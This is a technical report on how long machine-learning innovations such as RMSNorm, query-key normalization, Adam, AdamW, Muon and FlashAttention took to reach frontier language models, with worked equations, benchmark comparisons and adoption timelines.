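Only one of the table's five models from 2022 uses RMSNorm, but 15 of the first 16 from LLaMA onwards do. RMSNorm therefore reached majority adoption in February 2023, 40 months after publication. RoPE and SwiGLU became standard in the same month. Developers probably copied LLaMA's whole design, since independent evaluations of the three techniques are unlikely to have finished at the same time.

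LLaMA's developers took much of its design from earlier work. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) credits pre-norm to GPT-3, SwiGLU to PaLM and rotary embeddings to GPT-Neo. It cites Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm but gives no ablation comparing RMSNorm with layer normalization. Other developers had good reasons to copy the design. The 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and researchers could get the weights. Developers who kept the design could also reuse existing software and skip many tests. *TinyLlama* (2024), for example, explains its use of pre-norm and RMSNorm with the words "Following Llama".

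Merit still played some part in RMSNorm's spread. T5, Gopher and Chinchilla had used it before LLaMA, and tests by Narang and colleagues favoured it. Developers changed LLaMA's design when they had a reason to, for example by adding grouped-query attention or mixture-of-experts layers, but they kept RMSNorm. The first OLMo model used layer normalization in 2024, and its successor switched to RMSNorm.

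RMSNorm's merits can explain why labs kept using it, but the copying of LLaMA better explains when they adopted it. If LLaMA had used layer normalization, most open-weight models of 2023 would probably have done so too, with almost the same performance. The 40-month lag therefore mostly measures the wait for an influential model that happened to include RMSNorm, and is weak evidence of how long a lab needs to test the technique or build it in.

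### Query-key normalization

*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* proposed normalizing each query and key just before the attention layer compares them. The attention score is q·k/√d, where q and k are the query and key, each a list of d numbers. If the numbers in both lists triple during training, the score grows ninefold. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get 73 and 27 percent of the attention, but if those scores grow to 18 and 9, the first token gets 99.99 percent and the layer can hardly learn from the second. Normalization prevents this by controlling the size of q and k. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the form common today, which applies RMSNorm to both q and k.

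The original experiments covered five small translation datasets, where the method raised BLEU by an average of 0.928 points over an earlier system. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) called it useful but not dramatically important, and noted that it still needed tests on larger datasets. That was a fair reading, because runaway attention scores become more serious as models and inputs grow. *SwiftQK* (2026) traces the technique's use at scale to ViT-22B, Google's 22-billion-parameter image model from February 2023. Among language models, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 had adopted it by April 2025. The 54 months from publication to Qwen3 are again only an upper limit on the time to adoption.

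Query and key normalization has become harder to integrate as attention has changed. Some recent open models normalize the full query or key across all heads. If engineers split the heads across several chips, the chips must exchange partial sums before any can finish normalizing. *SwiftQK* aims to reduce the overhead of that exchange. Multi-head latent attention is also hard to combine with normalization, because it stores only compressed keys and normalization needs the full ones. *QK-Normed MLA* proposes a way to combine the two.

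### Networks without normalization

Removing normalization would save more than simplifying it, but the results in language models have been poor. Zhang and Sennrich's translation transformer failed to train without it. Narang and colleagues replaced it with Fixup, which relies on careful starting values, and with ReZero, which relies on learned scaling. The final losses were 2.067 with Fixup and 1.939 with ReZero, compared with 1.838 for the standard model.

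Image networks have come closer than language models to doing without normalization. In February 2021, DeepMind published NFNet, a competitive image network without normalization layers. Fourteen months later, the company used an NFNet to process images in Flamingo, a system that answers questions about pictures. Flamingo's language part was based on Chinchilla and kept RMSNorm. No publicly documented frontier language model appears to have dropped normalization altogether, and Raschka finds RMSNorm even in new designs that experiment heavily with attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

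## Optimizers: Adam's quick spread and the slow search for a replacement

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights, and it is used only during training. Adam was published in December 2014 and became the usual choice in about two and a half years. Researchers then proposed replacements for most of a decade, but frontier developers used almost none of them. Muon, the first to replace Adam for a large part of training, was used in a trillion-parameter model nine months after its debut in a public speed contest. Outsiders can't normally tell from a released model's weights which optimizer was used, so they can date these changes only when developers report them.

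### One step of Adam

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Researchers call it SGD, for stochastic gradient descent, when each gradient comes from a random batch of examples. If some weights have much larger gradients than others, a rate small enough for the first group hardly moves the second. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

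m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − α · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here t is the step number. The suggested settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that on the first step weight A has a gradient of 10 and weight B a gradient of 0.1. For B, m is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and v is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. Both averages are too small because they started at zero, so Adam divides them by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives 0.1 and 0.01. B then moves by 0.001 × 0.1/√0.01 = 0.001. A also moves by 0.001, by the same calculation. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would have moved A by 0.01 and B by 0.0001. Without the correction for starting at zero, Adam's first step would have been about three times as large.

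Suppose on the second step A's gradient is 10 again but B's changes to −0.1. A moves another 0.001 in the same direction. B's corrected average gradient is now about −0.005, so B moves back by only 0.00005. A weight therefore moves by about α when its gradients are steady and by much less when they keep changing sign. This makes α fairly easy to choose, since α is roughly the furthest a weight can move in one step.

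### From a preprint to the default

In May 2017, 29 months after Adam was published, *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) described it as the default algorithm in many deep learning frameworks, the software libraries researchers use to build networks. The transformer followed in June. Its developers trained it with Adam, changing β₂ to 0.98 and adding an elaborate learning rate schedule, according to *Optimization for Deep Learning Highlights in 2017* (2017).

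That post also lists Google's translation system of September 2016 among the leading results that still came from SGD, but Google used Adam for the first 60,000 steps before switching to SGD. Adam's first-adoption lag is 21 months if this system counts, or 30 months if a model has to use Adam for the whole of training.

The Adam paper had about 15,000 citations by January 2019, when the review *Deep learning-based electroencephalography analysis* (2019) appeared. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, gives 26,000 for August and 33,000 for December. Citations don't measure use, but the January review also found that, among studies applying deep learning to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, the share using Adam rose from 31.9 percent in 2017 to 52.6 percent in 2018. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, since fewer papers in 2018 left out the optimizer's name.

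A table in *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022) lists 7,532 papers for Adam and 130 for momentum, an older method that averages past gradients without rescaling them. The ratio probably doesn't reflect actual use accurately, because the table lists only 45 papers for AdamW, a version of Adam that was already common in language modelling.

### The case against Adam in 2017

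Wilson and colleagues thought the field was making a mistake. They compared Adam and two similar adaptive optimizers with SGD, with and without momentum, on one image task and three language tasks. For each optimizer they tried at least five initial learning rates and two ways of lowering the rate during training. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, SGD had a test error of 7.65 percent and the best adaptive optimizer 9.60 percent. On one of the two tasks that involved parsing the grammar of sentences, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11 on the usual measure. Adam reached its score after 6 passes through the data, while SGD took 18 to match it.

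More worryingly, Wilson and colleagues found that Adam could do better on the training examples and still do worse on new ones. They also constructed a classification problem in which gradient descent makes no errors on new examples, while the adaptive methods put all of them in the same class. They admitted they did not know exactly why Adam "remains incredibly popular."

Three of the four tasks involved language, which rules out Sun's suspicion that the criticism had little effect because the experiments covered only image classification. But the language networks were small LSTMs trained on the same text many times (200 for *War and Peace*), so they could easily have memorised it.

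Large language models rarely have that opportunity. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) trained models on up to 193 billion tokens from a collection of about 4.1 trillion. For every optimizer, the loss on new text roughly tracked the training loss. When the two losses move together, an optimizer that fits the training data faster also produces the better model, so most of the 2017 objection no longer applies.

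Transformers also proved hard to train with SGD. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) connects Adam's advantage on them to differences between blocks of weights. The loss is much more sharply curved in some blocks than in others, so no single learning rate suits the whole network.

Another reply is that Wilson and colleagues left ε at its default. If ε is very large, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) note in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* that Adam can approximate SGD when all its settings are tuned. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore never do much worse than SGD, though few people in 2017 treated ε as a setting to tune.

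Sun describes later work that found an error in the original proof that Adam converges and gave simple examples in which Adam never settles on a solution. The proposed correction, AMSGrad, performed about the same or slightly worse in practice, and most developers stayed with Adam. As with batch normalization, they could measure the benefit but had no sound explanation for it.

### AdamW and decoupled weight decay

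Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter published a more successful correction in November 2017. Weight decay keeps weights small by shrinking each one slightly at every step. Many libraries implemented it by adding λw to the gradient, where w is the weight and λ sets the strength of the decay. This works for plain gradient descent, but Adam then divides the added term by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. If λw is 0.1, a weight with typical gradients of 10 gets a decay term of about 0.01, while a weight with typical gradients of 1 gets about 0.1. The unintended result is that the weights with the largest gradients decay the least.

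AdamW takes the decay out of the gradient and applies it separately:

w ← w − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

Decoupling weight decay from the gradient-based update improved Adam's results on image classification enough for it to compete with SGD with momentum. It also let developers tune the learning rate and weight decay more independently.

OpenAI used this form of weight decay in GPT-1 in June 2018, seven months after the paper. DeepMind trained Gopher with ordinary Adam in late 2020 and didn't switch to AdamW until Chinchilla, published in March 2022, 52 months after the paper. It reported that the switch improved the model. AdamW requires only a small code change and can be tested on small models, so difficulty of integration can't explain why DeepMind took so much longer than OpenAI. DeepMind probably gave the technique a low priority because its models already trained well.

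### A hundred proposals and weak comparisons

Adam and AdamW then kept their position as the number of alternatives grew. *DeepOBS* (Schneider, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gave two reasons why most proposed optimizers attracted few users. First, many were hard to program, and practitioners ignored methods that the popular frameworks did not include. Second, researchers tended to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so readers couldn't tell which improvements were real. The software available in 2017 fits the first reason. Wilson and colleagues found Adam in all three frameworks they used, with the same default β₁ and β₂ in each, while one framework lacked the competing RMSProp and the default settings of other optimizers differed between frameworks.

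Schmidt and colleagues, who had no optimizer of their own to promote, listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested fifteen popular ones on eight tasks. They used four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, for a total of 53,760 training runs. No newer method consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one, so a developer with limited compute had little reason to study the alternatives. However, the tasks were small. The longest took about five and a half hours on one chip, and none used a transformer.

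Language model pretraining gave researchers a stronger incentive to look for a better optimizer. Wen and colleagues estimated that pretraining made up more than 95 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training cost, so an optimizer that worked twice as fast would have cut that cost nearly in half. Several papers, including those on Sophia and MARS, claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW, but the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek kept using AdamW.

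### The benchmarks of 2025

In September 2025, Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten alternatives on transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They defined the speed-up as

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the new optimizer needs

for the same final loss. If AdamW needs 110 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 100 billion, the speed-up is 1.1.

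The tuning had three phases. In the first, the team tuned each optimizer in six small settings by varying one hyperparameter at a time. Hyperparameters are values chosen before training, such as the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The team kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the search until no change did. In the second phase, it searched in six more settings, but only over hyperparameters whose best value changed with model size or the amount of data. In the third, it fitted formulas to those best values and used them to predict good values for models with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, a full search at that size gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss with the predicted values.

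Most of the advertised gains disappeared in fairer comparisons. Several earlier papers had compared their optimizer with AdamW at a learning rate taken from GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimizer was also unfair, because the best weight decay is about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer discovered by a search program, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Some papers had also compared optimizers before training finished, but loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls, so the optimizer that is ahead halfway through may end up behind.

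No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of rescaling each weight separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, which saves 9 percent of the tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but not a better average score on ten language tests (66.98 versus 67.15). The team fitted a trend to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

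A second 2025 benchmark, by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently. AdEMAMix and MARS, two methods closer to Adam, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, which give noisy gradients and favour methods that average the noise away, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Frontier runs use millions of tokens per batch, so the results from larger batches are probably the better guide. Since two careful, well-tuned studies produced different rankings, a lab still has to run its own tests.

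### How Muon changes a matrix of weights

Muon starts with a running average of past gradients, as Adam does. For a whole layer, that average is a matrix M, which stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. A few directions usually dominate. Muon orthogonalizes M, which means it keeps the directions but sets all the factors to roughly 1. If M has stretch factors of 10 and 0.1, both become about 1 in the update, so the weights change about equally in both directions instead of almost entirely in the first.

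Calculating this exactly is slow on graphics chips, so Muon approximates it with repeated multiplications:

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each repetition changes a stretch factor s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With the textbook values a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a factor of 1 stays at 1. Muon first scales the matrix so that no factor exceeds 1, and uses different coefficients that raise small factors faster. Five repetitions are enough. AdamW still trains the weights that convert tokens to numbers and back, so models "trained with Muon" use both optimizers.

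### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, introduced Muon in October 2024 in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the contest's speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. In a similar contest on CIFAR-10, it cut the time to reach 94 percent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip. These contests avoided the main weakness of optimizer papers, which is poorly tuned baselines, because rivals seeking the record had already tuned the baseline as well as they could. Anyone could also run the winning code.

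The Chinese company Moonshot AI noticed quickly. Jianlin Su, who had developed RoPE, worked there and wrote an essay on why the company chose Muon, which *muon muonclip* (2026) discusses. In February 2025 Moonshot published Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) lists the two changes that Moonshot made for this scale. One was AdamW's weight decay. The other was an adjustment of the size of each update, which *MeqMuon* (2026) gives in a form equivalent to:

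w ← w − η(ρ√max(m, n) · O + λw)

O is the orthogonalized matrix, with m rows and n columns. Its entries have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n), so without scaling, larger matrices would get smaller changes per weight. For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, that size is 1/64. Multiplying by √max(m, n), which is 64 here, brings it to 1, and ρ = 0.2 then reduces it to about the size of an AdamW update. A team can largely keep the learning rate and weight decay it tuned for AdamW, which removes a good deal of testing.

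Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues point out that those comparisons covered only one ratio of data to model size, the one at which Muon does best.

Muon also had to run efficiently on thousands of chips. In theory, the extra arithmetic is small. For an n-by-m matrix whose shorter side is m, five repetitions take at most 30nm² operations, while training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6nmB:

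overhead = 30nm² ÷ 6nmB = 5m/B

Llama 3's largest model has matrices whose shorter side is 16,384 and was trained with batches of 16 million tokens, so the overhead would be 0.5 percent. *Dion* (April 2025) objected that existing software could not achieve this, because chips that shared a matrix repeated the same work. It estimated that the feed-forward matrices would take about 24 seconds per step, or more than nine months over roughly a million steps. *Dion* was presenting a rival optimizer, but its estimate shows that an efficient formula can be unusable until engineers rewrite the code around it.

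The next problem appeared in a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Its attention scores rose above 1,000, high enough to threaten the stability of training. Query-key normalization is hard to combine with the multi-head latent attention in Moonshot's design, so the company instead shrank the weights that produce the queries and keys. After every step, the program finds the largest score S in each attention head. If S is above 100, it multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, it halves both sets, which reduces the score to 100.

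Moonshot called the combination MuonClip and used it to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The company reported no sudden jumps in the loss during the entire run.

| Date | Model | Parameters (active) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Speed-contest model | 124 million | New training record |
| February 2025 | Moonlight | 16 billion (3 billion) | Works with weight decay and rescaled updates |
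| Before July 2025 | Moonshot's mid-sized test | 53 billion (9 billion) | Attention scores above 1,000 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Stable over 15.5 trillion tokens |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | Second company at this size |

Training Moonlight took about 10²³ FLOP and training Kimi K2 about 3 × 10²⁴, by the 6ND formula, so Moonshot's published test used around a thirtieth of the final model's compute. The fault in the attention scores appeared only at a size between the two, much as Hyper-Connections had failed at 27 billion parameters after working at 7 billion.

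Other Chinese developers also adopted Muon. Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model released the same month as Kimi K2. According to *MeqMuon*, DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's version with ρ = 0.18 instead of 0.2. These choices are evidence against the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, since each company had a strong reason to check before using so much compute. But the companies have not published a full-sized AdamW run for comparison, which would require as much compute again, so the size of the gain at that scale is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the optimizers of their current models, so it is impossible to tell from public records whether Muon has reached majority adoption.

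### Where the months went

| Optimizer | Published | First adoption | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | December 2014 | Google's translation system: 21 months | Transformer: 30 months |
| AdamW | November 2017 | GPT-1: 7 months | Chinchilla: 52 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2: 9 months | DeepSeek V4: 18 months |

Muon's nine-month lag is the easiest to divide into stages. From October to February, Moonshot heard of Muon, tested it at small sizes and trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, so diffusion took less than four months. From February to July, Moonshot ran the mid-sized test, developed the clipping method, and pretrained and post-trained Kimi K2. Verification and integration overlapped throughout, since Moonshot wrote the distributed code for the same models it used to test the optimizer. The final run probably took much of the last five months, so faster reading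 and coding could have shortened the lag by a few months but not removed most of it.

DeepSeek's 18 months probably include more waiting. DeepSeek-V3 came out two months after Muon, too soon to use it, and the company's models over the following year were mostly further-trained versions of V3. Switching optimizers partway through would have brought little benefit. *MuonAll* reports that when Moonshot fine-tuned another developer's finished model, Muon only matched AdamW. A lab gets the full benefit only by pretraining a new model with Muon from the start, which DeepSeek next did on a large scale for V4.

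Adam's lag is harder to split. Integration took little time because the rule is a few lines of code, the frameworks soon included it, and a researcher could test it on one chip in a day. Google's use of Adam for only the first part of training in 2016 suggests that its engineers knew the method well and had tested it, but still trusted SGD to finish training. The 30 months from Adam to the transformer also depend on when Google invented the transformer, which had nothing to do with Adam.

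## FlashAttention and other speed-ups that leave the result unchanged

FlashAttention is the best-known exact speed-up, meaning a faster way to compute the same result, apart from rounding. Because its attention outputs match those of the ordinary method, a lab can evaluate it more easily than a new optimizer, which the lab has to test by training models. FlashAttention appeared in May 2022 and reached a frontier system within nine months. Engineers have had to rewrite it for each new generation of chips since then.

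### Why memory traffic limits ordinary attention

Graphics chips do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. NVIDIA's A100, a common training chip in 2022, can do 312 trillion operations a second when multiplying matrices, but its main memory delivers only 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes a second. Each of the chip's 108 small processors also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these memories are about ten times as fast as the main one.

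For a text of N tokens, an attention head computes:

S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, with one row of d numbers per token. For N tokens, S and P each have N × N entries. Ordinary code writes S to main memory, reads it back to compute P, writes P, and then reads P back to multiply it by V. With 1,024 tokens, 16 heads and 64 texts at a time, S alone has about a billion entries and takes up 2 gigabytes.

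Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary attention with FlashAttention at one set of dimensions, including the computation of gradients. Ordinary attention moved 40.3 gigabytes of data and took 41.7 milliseconds. Moving that much data takes at least 20 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic, but it moved only 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds.

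### Tiles and the running softmax

FlashAttention divides the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough to fit in on-chip memory. It loads one tile of queries and one of keys and values, computes their scores, updates a running result and discards the scores, so it never writes the full score matrix S to main memory.

The softmax is hard to compute one tile at a time because it divides each exponential by the sum over the whole row. Programs also first subtract the row's largest score from every score, since e⁸⁹ is too large for the usual number formats. This doesn't change the result, but it requires knowing the largest score, which may be in the last tile.

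The solution is to keep three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values (o). When a tile with scores sᵢ and values vᵢ arrives, the program updates them:

m′ = max(m, largest sᵢ)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ exp(sᵢ − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) · o + Σ exp(sᵢ − m′) · vᵢ

After the last tile, the output is o/ℓ. Suppose a query's scores with four tokens are 1, 2, 4 and 3, the tokens' values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two tokens.

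| Tile | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 and 2 | 2 | e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368 | 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.68 |
| Scores 4 and 3 | 4 | 1.368e⁻² + 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.553 | 23.68e⁻² + 30 + 40e⁻¹ = 47.92 |

The output is 47.92/1.553 = 30.86. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives shares of 0.032, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.237, and the weighted average of the values is again 30.86. The two results always agree because multiplying by the correction factor, here e⁻², converts totals calculated with the old maximum of 2 into totals for the new maximum of 4.

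In training, the backward pass uses P again to compute the gradients. Ordinary code keeps P in main memory until then. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax totals for each row, and recomputes S and P tile by tile on the chip. The recomputation adds arithmetic, but it's still faster than fetching P. Attention's memory use then grows in proportion to N instead of N².

Dao and colleagues also proved that traffic to main memory falls from order N² to order N²d²/M, where N is the sequence length, d is the dimension of each attention head, and M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. With d = 64 and 100 kilobytes of two-byte numbers, M/d² is about 12, so traffic should fall roughly twelvefold, ignoring constant factors. They measured a ninefold reduction.

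### The forerunners and the first measurements

The running softmax was four years old when FlashAttention was published. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, proved that it was exact and used it to make the softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on an NVIDIA chip. They noted that merging the softmax with the layer before it would save another trip to memory but be "more challenging". FlashAttention does this kind of merging for the whole attention computation.

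*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) applied the running softmax to attention five months before FlashAttention. For 16,384 tokens, the paper's program reduced the extra memory from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes, but it ran 13 percent slower than ordinary attention, and 35 percent slower when it also computed gradients. Rabe and Staats tested it on Google's TPU chips, whose memory and arithmetic speeds were already better balanced. The technique saved memory on any chip, but it saved time only with suitable hardware and code.

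Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention as a single kernel for NVIDIA chips. On eight A100s, it cut the time to train BERT-large, a language model from 2018, from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes. Training GPT-2 medium took 6.9 days, compared with 11.5 days with the Megatron-LM software and 21.0 with Hugging Face's. The three versions predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 14.3, 14.3 and 14.2. The 1.7-fold gain over Megatron-LM is a better guide to what a frontier lab could expect than the threefold gain over Hugging Face's software, because large labs already had efficient code.

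The benefit also depends on text length. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the original FlashAttention kernel made training a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1.3 times as fast with texts of about 2,000 tokens and 2.4 times as fast with 8,000. Developers therefore had more reason to adopt it as they moved to longer texts.

### Did adoption take 24 months?

Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, used a closely related kernel from the company's xformers library. The kernel's forward pass was inspired by Rabe and Staats, and its backward pass came from FlashAttention. If this counts as adopting FlashAttention, first adoption and outside adoption both took nine months. Meta started training LLaMA around December 2022, so it had chosen the kernel within about seven months of the FlashAttention paper.

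PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, included FlashAttention. PyTorch is the most widely used deep learning framework, so from then on most developers could use FlashAttention by calling a standard function. By July, 14 months after the first paper, Dao was describing "wide adoption in large-scale training and inference".

lambpetros puts the time from publication to standard practice at about 24 months. That timeline gives January 2024, when PyTorch 2.2 added FlashAttention-2, as the date when the technique became a standard library call. But PyTorch had included the original kernel ten months earlier, and FlashAttention-2 was only six months old. The timeline ends in May 2024, citing Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 as models that relied on kernels of this kind. These examples show that the technique was standard by 2024, but they can't show that it wasn't standard in 2023.

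It isn't possible to say exactly when most frontier models had adopted FlashAttention, because it leaves no trace in a model's weights or design, and outsiders learn about it only if the developers mention it. For openly documented models trained on NVIDIA chips, the evidence from LLaMA, PyTorch and Dao suggests that most used it by about the middle of 2023, or 10 to 14 months after publication. Google's models are harder to count, since Google trains on TPUs and had less to gain. Twenty-four months is best treated as an upper limit.

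### Checking a speed-up without training a model

Meta had to train models to test grouped-query attention, because that technique changes what the network computes. To test an exact speed-up, engineers can run the old and new code on the same inputs, compare the outputs and gradients, and time a few training steps. At the pace estimated earlier for the largest Llama 2 model, timing 100 steps would take about ten minutes.

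Rabe and Staats checked their method in much the same way. Its outputs matched those of ordinary attention to within 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. They also trained a translation model with each type of attention, and the final accuracies were 62.69 and 62.59 percent.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that a quarter of the innovations it catalogued needed negligible compute, and explains this by the same reasoning. It still lists 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for FlashAttention, because Dao and colleagues trained complete models to demonstrate the benefit. That is less than a thousandth of the compute for the largest Llama 2 model, and another lab would not have to repeat that training.

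An exact speed-up can also avoid most of the waiting time because it leaves the model's design unchanged. A team can introduce a new kernel after the design freeze, between checkpoints of a training run, or in the software that serves a finished model.

FlashAttention's results still differ slightly from those of ordinary attention, because computers keep a limited number of digits and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden, Hsia and colleagues, 2024) found that FlashAttention deviated about ten times as much as ordinary attention in a single forward pass with BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The paper estimated that the effect on the trained weights was still two to five times smaller than that of low-precision training, which labs already accept. By contrast, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues,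 2024) found that with FP16, another 16-bit format, FlashAttention's error relative to a very precise reference was 1.7 times smaller than that of ordinary attention, because the kernel keeps its intermediate results in 32 bits.

Some faults take longer to appear. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes a training run that diverged, which its developers traced to PyTorch's FlashAttention kernel. They compared the kernel's gradients with those of a plain 32-bit implementation, using a copy of the model saved when the problem appeared. A comparison on random inputs before training could have missed this, so the check is worth repeating on saved copies during a run.

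Some fast kernels are not exact. FlashAttention-3 has an 8-bit mode that is about 1.6 times as fast as its 16-bit mode, but its error is about 48 times as large. A lab would have to train with the 8-bit mode to find out whether the error matters, and Shah and colleagues left the mode's effects on large-scale training to future work.

### A new kernel for every chip

Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that FlashAttention needed a new low-level program for each variant of attention, and that the programs might not carry over to other chips. Later versions confirm the second point. The table shows how much of a chip's peak speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication each version reached.

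| Version | Chip and first shipments | Kernel paper | Months after the chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100, May 2020 | May 2022 | 24 | 25–40% |
| 2 | A100, May 2020 | July 2023 | 38 | 50–73% |
| 3 | H100, October 2022 | July 2024 | 21 | up to 75% |
| 4 | B200, late 2024 | March 2026 | about 16 | up to 71% |

The first two delays include the time it took to invent and improve the algorithm. The delay before FlashAttention-3 shows more clearly how long it takes to adapt to a new chip. The H100's peak speed is more than three times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2 reached only 335 trillion operations a second on the H100, about 35 percent of that chip's peak, compared with up to 230 trillion on the A100.

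One cause was the exponentials in the softmax, which a separate unit on the chip computes. With a head dimension of 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the H100's exponential unit is 256 times slower than its matrix units, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. If the chip does the two in sequence, the matrix units are idle for a third of the time. FlashAttention-3 computes the softmax for one tile while the matrix units work on another.

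The B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but kept the same exponential unit, so the two steps now take equally long. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial, which runs on other parts of the chip. The approximation is hundreds of times less accurate than the exponential unit, but rounding to 16 bits introduces a much larger error than the approximation does.

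Version 4 also changes the running softmax, rescaling the totals only when the maximum rises enough to change them by a factor of more than 256. In the example above, the factor is e², or about 7.4, so version 4 would keep subtracting 2. The totals would then be ℓ = 11.48 and o = 354.1, and the output would still be 30.86. Zadouri and colleagues couldn't simply port version 3, because the H100's matrix instructions don't run on the B200.

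The delays in the table overstate how long labs lacked a fast attention kernel. NVIDIA's library, cuDNN, already had attention code tuned for the H100 when version 3 came out. On the B200, version 4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13. Version 4's developers first released code eight months before their *FlashAttention-4* blog post, so around mid-2025 if the post came out with the paper. They report that newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same optimizations and are about as fast as version 4. Large labs may also have private kernels.

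Engineers keep finding improvements long after a chip is released. In September 2026, almost two years after the B200 first shipped, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) beat FlashAttention-4 on that chip by an average of 7.3 percent. Even chips of the same generation can need different code. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels written for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell chips can't make full use of the data-centre ones, which move data differently. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) describes how developers who brought FlashAttention to a type of AMD chip also had to retest its rounding errors.

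Better tools are making attention kernels faster to develop. Version 4 of FlashAttention is written in a Python-based language, which cut the time to compile one forward-pass kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5. Coding agents now write attention kernels too, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) compares some of these kernels with versions 3 and 4.

### ZeRO: little computation, many chips

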